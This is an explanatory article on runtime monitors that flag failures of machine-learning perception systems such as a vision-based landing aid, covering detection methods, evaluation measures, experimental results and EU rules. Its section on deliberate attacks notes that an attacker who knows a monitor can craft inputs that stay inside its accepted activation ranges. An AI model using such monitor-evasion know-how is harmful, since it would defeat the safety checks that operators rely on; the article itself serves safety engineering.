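# Runtime self-monitors that explain their alarms in safety-critical AI: what they detect and how reliable their explanations are

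## What is a runtime self-monitor, and what does it tell an operator?

A runtime self-monitor is a component that checks a deployed AI model while it runs. It either accepts or rejects each input or output, or tracks the model's behaviour over time and raises an alarm when it starts to look abnormal. Engineers build monitors for systems whose mistakes can hurt people, such as landing aids, driverless cars and surgical robots, because testing before release cannot cover every situation these systems will meet.

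Some monitors also give the operator a reason for the alarm. The operator is the person who must act on it, such as a pilot, radiologist, plant operator or drone supervisor. A monitor of this kind can be called an "explanation sentinel", though this is a descriptive label and not an established technical term.

### A foggy image on final approach

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a landing aid for small aircraft built by the company Daedalean. It uses a forward-looking camera and a neural network, a program that developers train on examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. The network finds the runway in each image. The software then works out the aircraft's position and its deviation from the correct glide path from the runway's place in the image, and a cockpit display shows both to the pilot. Daedalean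 designed the system for hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility.

Now suppose fog almost hides the runway's edges in the camera image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to catch this, using checks before and after the network. The first check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the permitted approach, such as at most 10 degrees of roll and a distance of at most 3 nautical miles. The foggy image passes because the aircraft is within those limits. The second check measures simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and compares them with their range in the training images. If the fog is thick enough, at least one property falls out of range, and the monitor rejects the image before it reaches the network. If the image had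 passed, a third check would have looked for signs of trouble in the network's internal values.

Daedalean's design has separate functions for monitoring image characteristics, deciding whether to enable the system's output, and signalling the pilot to abort the landing. The pilot then goes around, which means climbing away to try again or land elsewhere. An explanation sentinel would add a rationale, the reason shown to the operator. This might be a line of text ("far fewer edges than in the training images") or the image with the washed-out area highlighted. The monitors that Dario and colleagues built don't produce a rationale, but their second check provides the information for one, because it has to establish which property left its range.

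A monitor's verdict (something is wrong) is separate from its reason (why), and a monitor can get one right and the other wrong. The reason matters because the right response to an alarm depends on its cause. A pilot should go around if the cause is fog, but can switch off the landing aid and land by eye if the cause is a faulty camera on a clear day. Automatic recovery also depends on the cause. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), explains that a backup sensor helps when the camera is broken, but not when the camera works and the model fails on something unusual, such as an overturned truck.

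Explaining an anomaly is also harder than detecting one. Dario and colleagues point out that when a check on the network's internal numbers finds an anomaly, nobody can be sure whether the image was unusual or the network misread an ordinary one.

### Where monitors came from

Monitors are older than modern machine learning. They come from dependability engineering, the discipline of keeping systems safe when parts of them fail. Ferreira and colleagues list some of the names used for them in that field, including safety kernels, safety bags and emergency layers. Engineers analyse the hazards, write down a property that must always hold, and build a small component that checks the property and triggers a corrective action if the property is violated. The component has to be simple because people will rely on it when they cannot rely on the rest of the system.

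Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers turn this safety objective into a rule that a machine can check, by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses. A monitor like this needs no separate explanation, because the rule is the reason it stops the robot.

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the simplex architecture in the 1990s. It pairs a sophisticated controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that performs modestly. Engineers have verified that the simple controller keeps the system safe from any starting state in a known set R. At each step, a small decision module takes the current state x and the command u that the sophisticated controller proposes, and predicts the next state f(x, u). If f(x, u) lies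 in R, the module lets the command through. Otherwise, it hands control to the simple controller. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it, whatever the sophisticated controller does.

The argument does need a correct x. A laser supplies x in the factory, but in the landing system it comes from the neural network, the part that nobody can verify. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional monitors often assume this state estimate is reliable.

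It is also hard to write a useful rule for the network itself. The obvious rule is that the box it draws must enclose the runway, but to check that, the monitor would have to locate the runway, and there is no straightforward way to do so without a neural network. Simpler sensors provide too little information. In an emergency braking system, for example, a laser can detect that something is in the road but not whether it is a pedestrian or another moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object would not be very useful. Rules about the network's inner workings, such as "this neuron must stay below 3.7", are easy to check but mean nothing to a safety engineer.

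The trouble comes from how developers make these systems. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by certification specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, that data determine what a machine-learning component does, rather than the instructions that determine what classical software does. A certifier therefore has no line of code to trace back to a written requirement. The usual measure of test coverage also stops working. Engineers use it to check that their tests have exercised every part of the code, but every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single image can score 100%.

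Researchers responded with monitors that learn statistical patterns from the model's training and treat departures from them as signs of possible failure. Earlier alarms meant that the system had broken a particular rule, but an alarm from a learned monitor means only that a case looks unlike the cases that went well, and somebody has to work out how it differs. Explanation sentinels are meant to identify that difference.

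### Three boundaries

A case can be "abnormal" by at least three standards, and writers on the subject often blur them.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, written down in advance, under which the system is meant to work. For the landing system, these include clear daylight and a fully visible runway. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data the model was trained on. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. Nobody can fully determine the model scope, since that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input.

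*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the differences with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it reliably. The detector may also fail on a sign that the training data cover adequately, because of the training settings its developers chose. That sign is inside the ODD and resembles the training data, but it is outside the model scope.

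Failures of the last kind are hard to detect because neither the written conditions nor the input's appearance indicates them. A model can also perform well on an input unlike anything in its training data, so an unusual input is only a rough sign of a wrong output. The training data may not match the written conditions either. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public runway dataset fell within the approach limits they had specified.

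### Who does the checking

"Self-monitor" covers three quite different arrangements.

In the first, a separate monitor runs its own calculation on the model's input or output, like the brightness check on the foggy image. A fault inside the network cannot corrupt a check on the input, but such a check has no access to the network's interpretation of the image.

The second type of monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. It often uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from those numbers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues for monitoring activations because an image can seem valid and yield a confident position estimate even when the internal features the model normally relies on are absent, in which case the system should discard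 the estimate. Both types of monitor can sit outside the network and leave it unmodified. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) notes that this spares developers retraining and preserves any certification the network already has.

In the third, the monitoring signal comes from the model itself. It may be a confidence score given with the answer or, with a language model, a sentence expressing uncertainty. This takes almost no extra computation. But the same computation produces both the signal and the answer, so whatever made the answer wrong may also have made the signal wrong. Neural networks are known for giving wrong answers with high confidence, which is why Ferreira and colleagues advise against using the networks' raw output scores to detect failures.

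Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks, so a careful design will probably combine several.

### Measuring the alarm and the reason

A monitor can raise a false alarm on a sound case or miss a bad one. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases on which it raises an alarm. Even when this rate is low, most alarms can be false if bad cases are rare. Suppose a landing system processes 1,000 images and gets 20 of them wrong. If the monitor catches 18 of the 20 and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also raises 49 false alarms on the 980 sound images. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, about 27%, are genuine. A pilot who learns that most alarms are false will start to ignore them.

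Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures and produces more false alarms. To compare monitors without settling on a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one:

AUROC = P(score of a bad case > score of a good case), with ties counting half.

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure is convenient but rather abstract, because an operator has to use one particular threshold. It also depends on what the researchers count as bad. A monitor that is excellent at picking out unusual images may be poor at picking out the ones the model gets wrong.

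The reason given for an alarm needs its own measure, faithfulness, which is how accurately the reason describes its subject. That subject may be the evidence, the detector's decision or the model's computation. For example, the message "image too dark" is faithful to the evidence if the image is dark, to the detector's decision if darkness set off the alarm, and to the model's computation only if darkness caused the network's error. The message can be faithful to the first two but not the third, and a pilot reading it has no way to tell.

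Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust in a system matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, such as when a pilot follows a displayed glide path that leads to the wrong place. The opposite mistake is ignoring the system when it is right. A good rationale should reduce both mistakes, so it should sometimes lower the operator's trust.

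### What the rules require

EASA argues for telling operators more because, as AI systems take on more authority, their users lose sight of the logic behind automatic decisions. EASA (2026) also warned a conference of aviation authorities that operators may trust such systems too much or too little. In Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024), the latest final version, EASA asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD and whether outputs stay within set limits of performance and confidence. It says users should have procedures for handling the monitoring results and should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. Explanations should be clear, relevant, well timed and valid, but EASA offers no method for demonstrating validity, the requirement closest to faithfulness. It sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations, and it does not ask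 for special explanation mechanisms in systems that only display information, such as Daedalean's landing aid. All this is guidance, not yet law. EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03, which extends to advanced automation, for comment until 12 August. The first binding rules are further along but also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the rules had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them.

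Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, applies beyond aviation. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. An alarm with a reason attached is one natural way to comply, though the article does not require one. The duties for high-risk systems have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Aircraft come under the Act indirectly, through aviation law, and EASA drafted its proposed rules in response to the chapter section that contains Article 14.

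## What can a monitor detect, and how does it compute an alarm?

A monitor can only detect faults that leave a trace in the data it reads. For example, a monitor that reads the aircraft's position will not detect a dirty lens, and one that reads the model's confidence will not detect an error the model makes with high confidence. Dario and colleagues sort monitors into three classes, which match the boundaries of the operational design domain, the training distribution and the model scope.

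### Three classes of monitor

An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers specified. It often needs sensors besides the camera, since an image may not show the aircraft's exact position. An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data, without using the model. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks the model's activations or output for signs that a particular answer is wrong, so it can run only after the model has at least partly processed the input.

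ODD monitors catch misuse, such as a night landing with a system meant for daylight. OOD monitors catch inputs that the system should handle but that its training data did not cover. These inputs may differ from the training data in appearance, as when snow or sensor damage degrades the image, or in content. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained on summer images that must detect people in winter clothes, and a dog crossing the road in front of a model that has no category for dogs. Out-of-model-scope monitors mainly catch the remaining errors, which the model makes on familiar kinds of input.

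Most writers use "OOD detection" more loosely. Many detectors called that read activations or outputs, so Dario and colleagues count them as out-of-model-scope monitors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the two terms by goal, finding unusual inputs or finding wrong answers, because researchers can score the same detector on either.

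### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

For a model that gives the answer f(x) to input x, when the right answer is Ω(x), Guérin and colleagues write the model scope as

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An ideal monitor accepts all inputs in D and rejects all others. Retraining the network changes D, and therefore the ideal monitor, even if the training data stay the same.

A network that sorts small photographs into ten categories illustrates the gap between "unusual" and "wrong". It got 93.7% of the original photographs right. As the researchers brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Yet it still recognised a cat at the brightest setting, and it mistook a frog in an unaltered photograph for a ship. A monitor that rejects unusual images would discard the correct answer about the cat and accept the wrong one about the frog. It is also unclear how bright an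 image must be to count as "unusual", since the network still got four out of five right after the first step.

Guérin and colleagues then calculated how much protection a perfect OOD detector would give. They simulated one by rejecting every test image they knew came from an unusual set, and repeated this for 27 such sets and two network designs. Where the unusual images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest were mistakes on ordinary images. With degraded or deliberately manipulated images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

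### Checks that run before the model

Rule checks are the simplest kind of ODD monitor. Dario and colleagues built one that compares six numbers with fixed limits. It limits distance and roll, and requires the descent angle to be between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, the sideways angle from the runway within 4 degrees, pitch between −8 and 0 degrees, and yaw within 10 degrees. Satellite positioning and motion sensors could supply these values in flight. The check takes almost no time, and engineers can verify and certify it like any other simple rule.

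A monitor can check a condition only if something measures the quantity involved. The written conditions also exclude fog and rain, but the dataset contains no weather information, so the monitor couldn't check for them. A position check also can't detect a damaged camera or an error inside the network, and it reacts only once the aircraft has crossed a limit. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a way to learn monitors that use a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD. The real flight tests reported in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023) provide some evidence that ODD monitoring can support both performance and safety.

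Limits on image properties fill part of the gap. Dario and colleagues adapted their version from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). They measure the brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in every training image. They then fit a smooth curve to the distribution of each property and find the limits outside which only a small share of training images, such as 1%, lies. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if any value is outside its limits.

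False alarms add up across properties. Suppose the limits cut off the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of training images on each property. If the four properties varied independently, about 8% of ordinary images (1 − 0.98⁴) would fail at least one check.

This method detects sensor noise, strong blur and bad lighting well. In tests on artificially degraded runway images, it caught almost every failure caused by noise but missed most failures under light fog. It can't detect unusual content in a normal-looking picture, such as an overturned truck in ordinary daylight. Because it ignores the model, it also rejects many degraded images that the model would have handled well.

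Reconstruction error can pick up some changes in content as well. It needs a second network, called an autoencoder, which squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train it on normal images only, so it becomes good at rebuilding those and tends to do badly on anything else. If xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the original, x̂ᵢ is its value in the rebuilt image and n is the number of pixels, the error is

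e(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

The monitor raises an alarm when e(x) exceeds a threshold. It can detect new objects and damaged images without access to the monitored model. Hodge and colleagues note that it is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training distribution, which may well include images of a runway in thin mist. It handles such inputs better if it also measures how unusual the short list of numbers is. But like every check on the input alone, it misses familiar images that the model gets wrong.

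### Confidence scores

An image classifier ends with one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, ... into positive shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest out-of-model-scope monitor takes the largest share the model assigns to any class as the model's confidence and raises an alarm if it is below a threshold. This detects some ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred sign that could be either of two kinds. It is much less dependable for new objects, because the shares must add up to 1 even when no class fits.

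In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) show that a network's confidence can be a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a network on three types of clothing and then showed it a fourth. The network tended to be as nearly certain about the unknown type as about the known ones, so only very high confidence thresholds, such as 0.9 or 0.99, would reject the unknown items. Training had rewarded confident answers on known classes but never doubt about anything else.

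The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose one image gives logits of (14, 11, 10) and another gives (4, 1, 0). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the highest class probability is 0.94 for both. The energy is about −14.1 for the first image and −4.1 for the second. Higher energy means weaker total evidence across the classes, so a monitor with a threshold of −10 would accept the first image and reject the second.

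That is not reliably an improvement. Hodge and colleagues report a comparison by Averly and Chao in which no score did best across all datasets and models, and plain softmax confidence did best overall. Guérin and colleagues found that ReAct, which clips the highest values in the network's last layer before either score is computed, helps detect errors.

Both scores need only the logits and take almost no computing time. Neither can detect a mistake that comes with normal, strong logits, and neither helps when an object detector misses the runway, because there is then no detection to score.

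### Distance from familiar activations

A monitor with access to the network's inner layers can check whether the activations themselves look familiar. One way is to measure their distance from the average activations of the training images. Ordinary distance is a poor choice, because some neurons vary widely and others hardly at all, and many of them rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If h is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the training average and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of neurons varies together, the distance is

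d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)].

Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But the Mahalanobis distance is about 1.0 for (1, 1) and 4.5 for (1, −1), because the second point goes against this pattern. With several classes, the monitor calculates the distance to each class's average and uses the smallest.

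The formula fits best when the activations for each class form a single oval cloud. If they form two separate clumps, the average falls in the empty space between them, and the monitor treats a point there as perfectly typical even though no training image produced similar activations.

Nearest-neighbour monitors avoid that assumption. They store the training activations, measure the distance from the new activations to the closest stored ones (or to the k-th closest, to reduce the influence of a single odd example), and raise an alarm if that distance is too large. Storing and searching the activations takes memory and time. A plain search through 50,000 stored examples of 500 numbers each needs 25 million subtractions per image.

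Both methods can detect new objects and sensor damage that produce unfamiliar activations, but not those that produce familiar ones. For example, if a network represents a scooter exactly as it represents a car, no monitor that reads only those activations can tell the two apart.

### Stored patterns and boxes

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early activation monitor that records only whether each neuron is on or off. The researchers used networks with ReLU layers, which replace negative values with zero, and counted a neuron as on if its value was above zero. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and stored the on/off pattern of every correctly classified image in a separate set for each class. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the new input's pattern isn't in the set for the predicted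 class.

Exact matching is too strict, so Cheng and colleagues let a new pattern differ from a stored one in a few neurons. If the stored pattern is 001 and the monitor allows one difference, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000.

They tested this on a network that misread 1.19% of a set of handwritten digits. With exact matching, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and the network had misread 10.7% of those. With two differences allowed, it flagged only 0.6%, and the network had misread 31.7% of those. Allowing two differences roughly tripled the share of alarms that were right, but these figures imply that the monitor then caught only about 16% of the network's errors, down from about 69%. On stop signs, with three differences allowed, the monitor flagged 4.58% of images, and more than half of those alarms were right.

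The method can't distinguish a barely active neuron from a very active one. The compact graph that stores the patterns becomes unmanageable beyond about 200 neurons, and Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory with a layer of only 84.

Their own solution was to store ranges. For each class, they record the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a layer near the output takes on correctly classified training images. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if any neuron is outside its range for the predicted class.

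For example, two neurons might have activations of (0.2, 1.1), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.3, 1.3) on three correct predictions. The box covers the range of each neuron, [0.2, 0.4] for the first and [0.9, 1.3] for the second. A new image gives (0.35, 1.8). The first value is in range, but 1.8 is above 1.3, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Another image gives (0.2, 0.9), a corner of the box. It passes, even though no correct prediction had both values this low and the nearest one is 0.2 away, the full width of the box. The point (0.41, 0.9) raises an alarm, although it is only 0.01 from a correct prediction. A nearest-neighbour monitor with a limit of 0.1 would raise an alarm for the first point and pass the second.

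An alarm from a box monitor proves that none of the images used to build the box gave activations like those that triggered it. The absence of an alarm proves much less, because most of the box may contain no activations from those images.

Henzinger and colleagues use clustering to remove some of the empty space. In the example, clustering would group (0.2, 1.1) with (0.3, 1.3) and leave (0.4, 0.9) on its own. The first group gets the box [0.2, 0.3] by [1.1, 1.3], and the monitor now raises an alarm for the corner point (0.2, 0.9). However, the box around the lone example is a single point, so it accepts only an exact copy of that example. Enlarging boxes reduces the resulting false alarms. If the original box, from before clustering, grows by 10% around its centre, it becomes [0.19, 0.41] by [0.88, 1.32], just large enough to accept (0.41, 0.9). Henzinger and colleagues enlarged their boxes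 by this much for traffic signs, where they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class.

The choice of examples used to build the box affects how many errors the monitor catches. Guérin and colleagues noticed that one of their networks had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and that such images tend to be outliers that stretch the box. Leaving them out raised the share of errors caught slightly, from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

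*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) builds separate boxes for the misclassified images. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in a "correct" box, reports "uncertain" if it falls in both a "correct" and an "incorrect" box, and rejects everything else. If the boxes still overlap after developers make them smaller, the network itself isn't separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

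Boxes detect activations that are out of range. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes nearly the opposite test, which is to raise an alarm when the expected features are missing. The method breaks the activations down into a few of 512 learned components, some of which respond to runway structure such as edges and threshold markings. If aⱼ is 1 when component j is present and 0 when it is absent, the score is

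p = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼaⱼ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant b can't be positive and the weights βⱼ can't be negative. The monitor therefore leans towards rejection by default, and each component it finds can only raise the score. Just 34 components were enough to separate images containing a runway from images without one, with an AUROC of 0.96. This was a fairly easy test, though. In a real approach, an error of more than two pixels in locating the runway's corners can shift the position estimate by hundreds of metres, and all the expected components might still be present.

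Activations can also reveal hardware faults. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Geissler and others that uses a summary of the spread of activations in each layer to detect silent data corruption, meaning errors in stored or processed numbers that cause no crash. Another monitor, by Yatbaz and others, checks activations for signs that a 3D detector has missed an object. It worked better with early layers than with the last one, so the layers near the output, which box monitors usually use, are not always the best choice.

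### Disagreement, jumps and drift

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. Developers train several networks from different starting points or with different designs, and the monitor raises an alarm when their answers diverge. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to the runway from a camera image as 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0 km. For the next image, they give 1.2, 2.0, 2.9, 1.6 and 2.3 km. The average is 2.0 km both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.06 to 0.58 km. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. It runs that network several times with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary.

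Disagreement among the models is good evidence that the training data didn't settle the answer, whether because the object is new or the image is poor. It doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share, and models trained on the same data will share some. Hodge and colleagues cite a judgement that ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which approximate a fuller statistical treatment of uncertainty, are insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time.

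Checks for consistency over time need only one model, since they compare its successive outputs. An object shouldn't vanish for one frame and then return, and a car shouldn't turn into a bicycle. In the landing system, an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart, so if the position estimate jumps by 200 metres, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. These checks catch flickering errors from any cause, including internal ones that leave the image looking normal. They miss steady errors, such as a glide path that is always 50 metres too far to the left. Dario and colleagues point out that someone also has to write the rules for each application.

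Drift is a gradual change in the inputs. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a check on a single image can detect at once, with the growth of plants around an agricultural robot, where each image differs only slightly from the previous one. To detect drift, a monitor compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. One measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For a property such as brightness, let F(b) be the share of training images with a brightness of at most b, and G(b) the same share among recent images. The distance is the largest gap between them:

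D = max over b of |F(b) − G(b)|.

If half of the training images have a brightness below 100 but 80% of the last thousand images do, D is at least 0.3. The monitor has to collect enough images for the comparison, so it's useful for deciding when to retrain a model but too slow to stop a bad landing. A rising rate of alarms from another monitor can also help with deciding when to retrain, and Cheng and colleagues suggest using unseen activation patterns in this way.

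### Access and computing time

| Method | What the monitor needs | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | Position, attitude or weather sensors | A few comparisons |
| Image-property limits | The image | A few passes over the pixels |
| Reconstruction error | The image and a second network | One run of the second network |
| Softmax or energy score | The logits | One sum over the classes |
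| Mahalanobis distance | Activations of d neurons | About d² multiplications per class |
| Nearest neighbours | Activations and N stored examples | About N × d subtractions in a plain search |
| On/off patterns | Activations of a ReLU layer | At most about d steps |
| Boxes | Activations | Up to 2d comparisons per box |
| Ensemble | Several trained models | One run of each model |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Control over the model's neurons | Several runs of the model |
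| Consistency over time | A series of outputs | A comparison with earlier outputs |

Schotschneider and colleagues warn that monitors that read activations often need a lot of computing power, but a box monitor tested by Henzinger and colleagues took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, even when it monitored several layers. Getting access to the activations can be harder than finding the computing power, because a company that buys a finished model from a supplier may receive only its outputs.

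### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial input is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail, usually with high confidence. The alteration can be physical. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of black lines painted on a road so that a car's model classifies them as a lane. They expect general-purpose monitors to miss such inputs. A softmax threshold does not flag a wrong output that has high confidence, and a small alteration can leave brightness and edges well within their limits. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can also search for an alteration that keeps the activations inside the box.

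Specialised monitors look for traces of the attack itself. One approach, which Schotschneider and colleagues attribute to Liu and others, measures how far an input can change before the model's output changes. This distance was much smaller for adversarial inputs than for correctly classified ones, probably because attackers tend to stop once the output changes. But the tests used small images of digits and everyday objects, and the calculation relies on formal verification, which is demanding for large networks. Kantaros and others transform the image slightly and check whether the output stays the same. Klingner and others use a model that estimates depth and labels each region of the image, and they compare the edges in both outputs with the edges in the image. An attack that changes only one output leaves a mismatch.

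## How many failures do monitors catch, and how many good outputs do they reject?

A monitor that rejects every input catches every failure but makes the system useless, so a catch rate means little without the number of good outputs the monitor rejects. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures that cover both. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work the system loses.

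To compute them, engineers give each output two scores. The safety score S is high if what follows is safe, and the mission score M is high if the system gets on with its job. If f is the model, m the monitor and f* an imaginary model that is always right, then, averaging over the test inputs,

safety gain = average of [S(f with m) − S(f)]

residual hazard = average of [S(f*) − S(f with m)]

availability cost = average of [M(f) − M(f with m)].

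Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor, since S(f with m) cancels out.

In the simplest scoring, the safety score is 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong answer, the mission score is 0 when it rejects a right answer, and each score is 1 otherwise. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs for which the monitor rejects a wrong answer. Residual hazard is the share for which it accepts a wrong answer, and availability cost is the share for which it rejects a right one. Recall, the share of failures caught, is safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and availability cost.

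The measures work for any monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applied them to a monitor meant to explain its alarms.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to test monitors for a vision-based landing system. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, to find runways in synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. After discarding images outside their approach limits, they had 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They tested the model on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data.

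An image counted as an error if even one box was wrong or missing. The overlap between a predicted box and the true one had to be at least 70% of the area the two covered together, while most applications require 50%. By this standard, the model failed on 20.2% of images, or about 447.

They then added the three monitors described earlier. The ODD monitor checks the approach limits, the OOD monitor checks four image properties, and the box monitor checks the logits. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other columns.

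| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD + box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD + box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

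Together, the monitors caught about 215 bad images and missed 232. They also rejected 688 of the 1,765 good images, a false-alarm rate of 39%. Roughly a quarter of the images they rejected were bad.

The model got about one image in five wrong, so about one in five rejections would have been correct if a monitor had rejected images at random. The ODD and OOD monitors did only slightly better than this. The box monitor did nearly twice as well as chance and reduced availability less than half as much as either of them. The model got 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted wrong, compared with 20.2% of all images.

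The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within its approved conditions. About a fifth of the test images lay outside the approach limits, and the system shouldn't rely on those even when the model finds the runway.

Dario and colleagues argue that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, because the combined safety gain (0.097) is fairly close to the sum of the separate gains (0.127). The monitors do catch largely different errors, but three monitors that rejected images at random would too, so this is weak evidence that each one catches the threats it was built for. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and better ones may well exist. They conclude that availability is still too low for a safety-critical system.

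### Damaged images

The same team then degraded the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect. The table gives some results for the other two monitors.

| Damage | Error rate without monitor | OOD: safety gain | OOD: availability cost | Box: safety gain | Box: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
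| None | 0.202 | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

Under heavy noise, the ranking of the OOD monitor and the box monitor reverses. The OOD monitor catches every error, while the box monitor catches about 6%. An output that the box monitor flags is then less likely to be wrong than one picked at random. The noise probably makes the model miss the runway altogether, so the box monitor has no detection to check.

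The OOD monitor's success is partly misleading, though, because it rejected every image in five of the 15 conditions. Rejecting everything makes sense when the model gets 82% of the images wrong, but less sense under medium defocus blur, where the model got 58% right. In heavy fog the model got 71% right, and the monitor rejected nearly all of its correct answers. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. They recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove the clearly damaged images, then using the box monitor for finer decisions.

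Both monitors failed on images with medium frosted blur. The blur nearly doubled the model's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as when they were undamaged.

### Why a good score on unusual images can mislead

Most researchers would have scored the OOD monitor on whether it spotted the damaged images, and it would have looked perfect under heavy noise. Guérin and colleagues object to this practice in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Detecting unusual inputs is a stand-in for detecting wrong answers, which makes sense only when wrong answers are hard to measure. Researchers can easily measure them by running the model on the labelled test images they already have.

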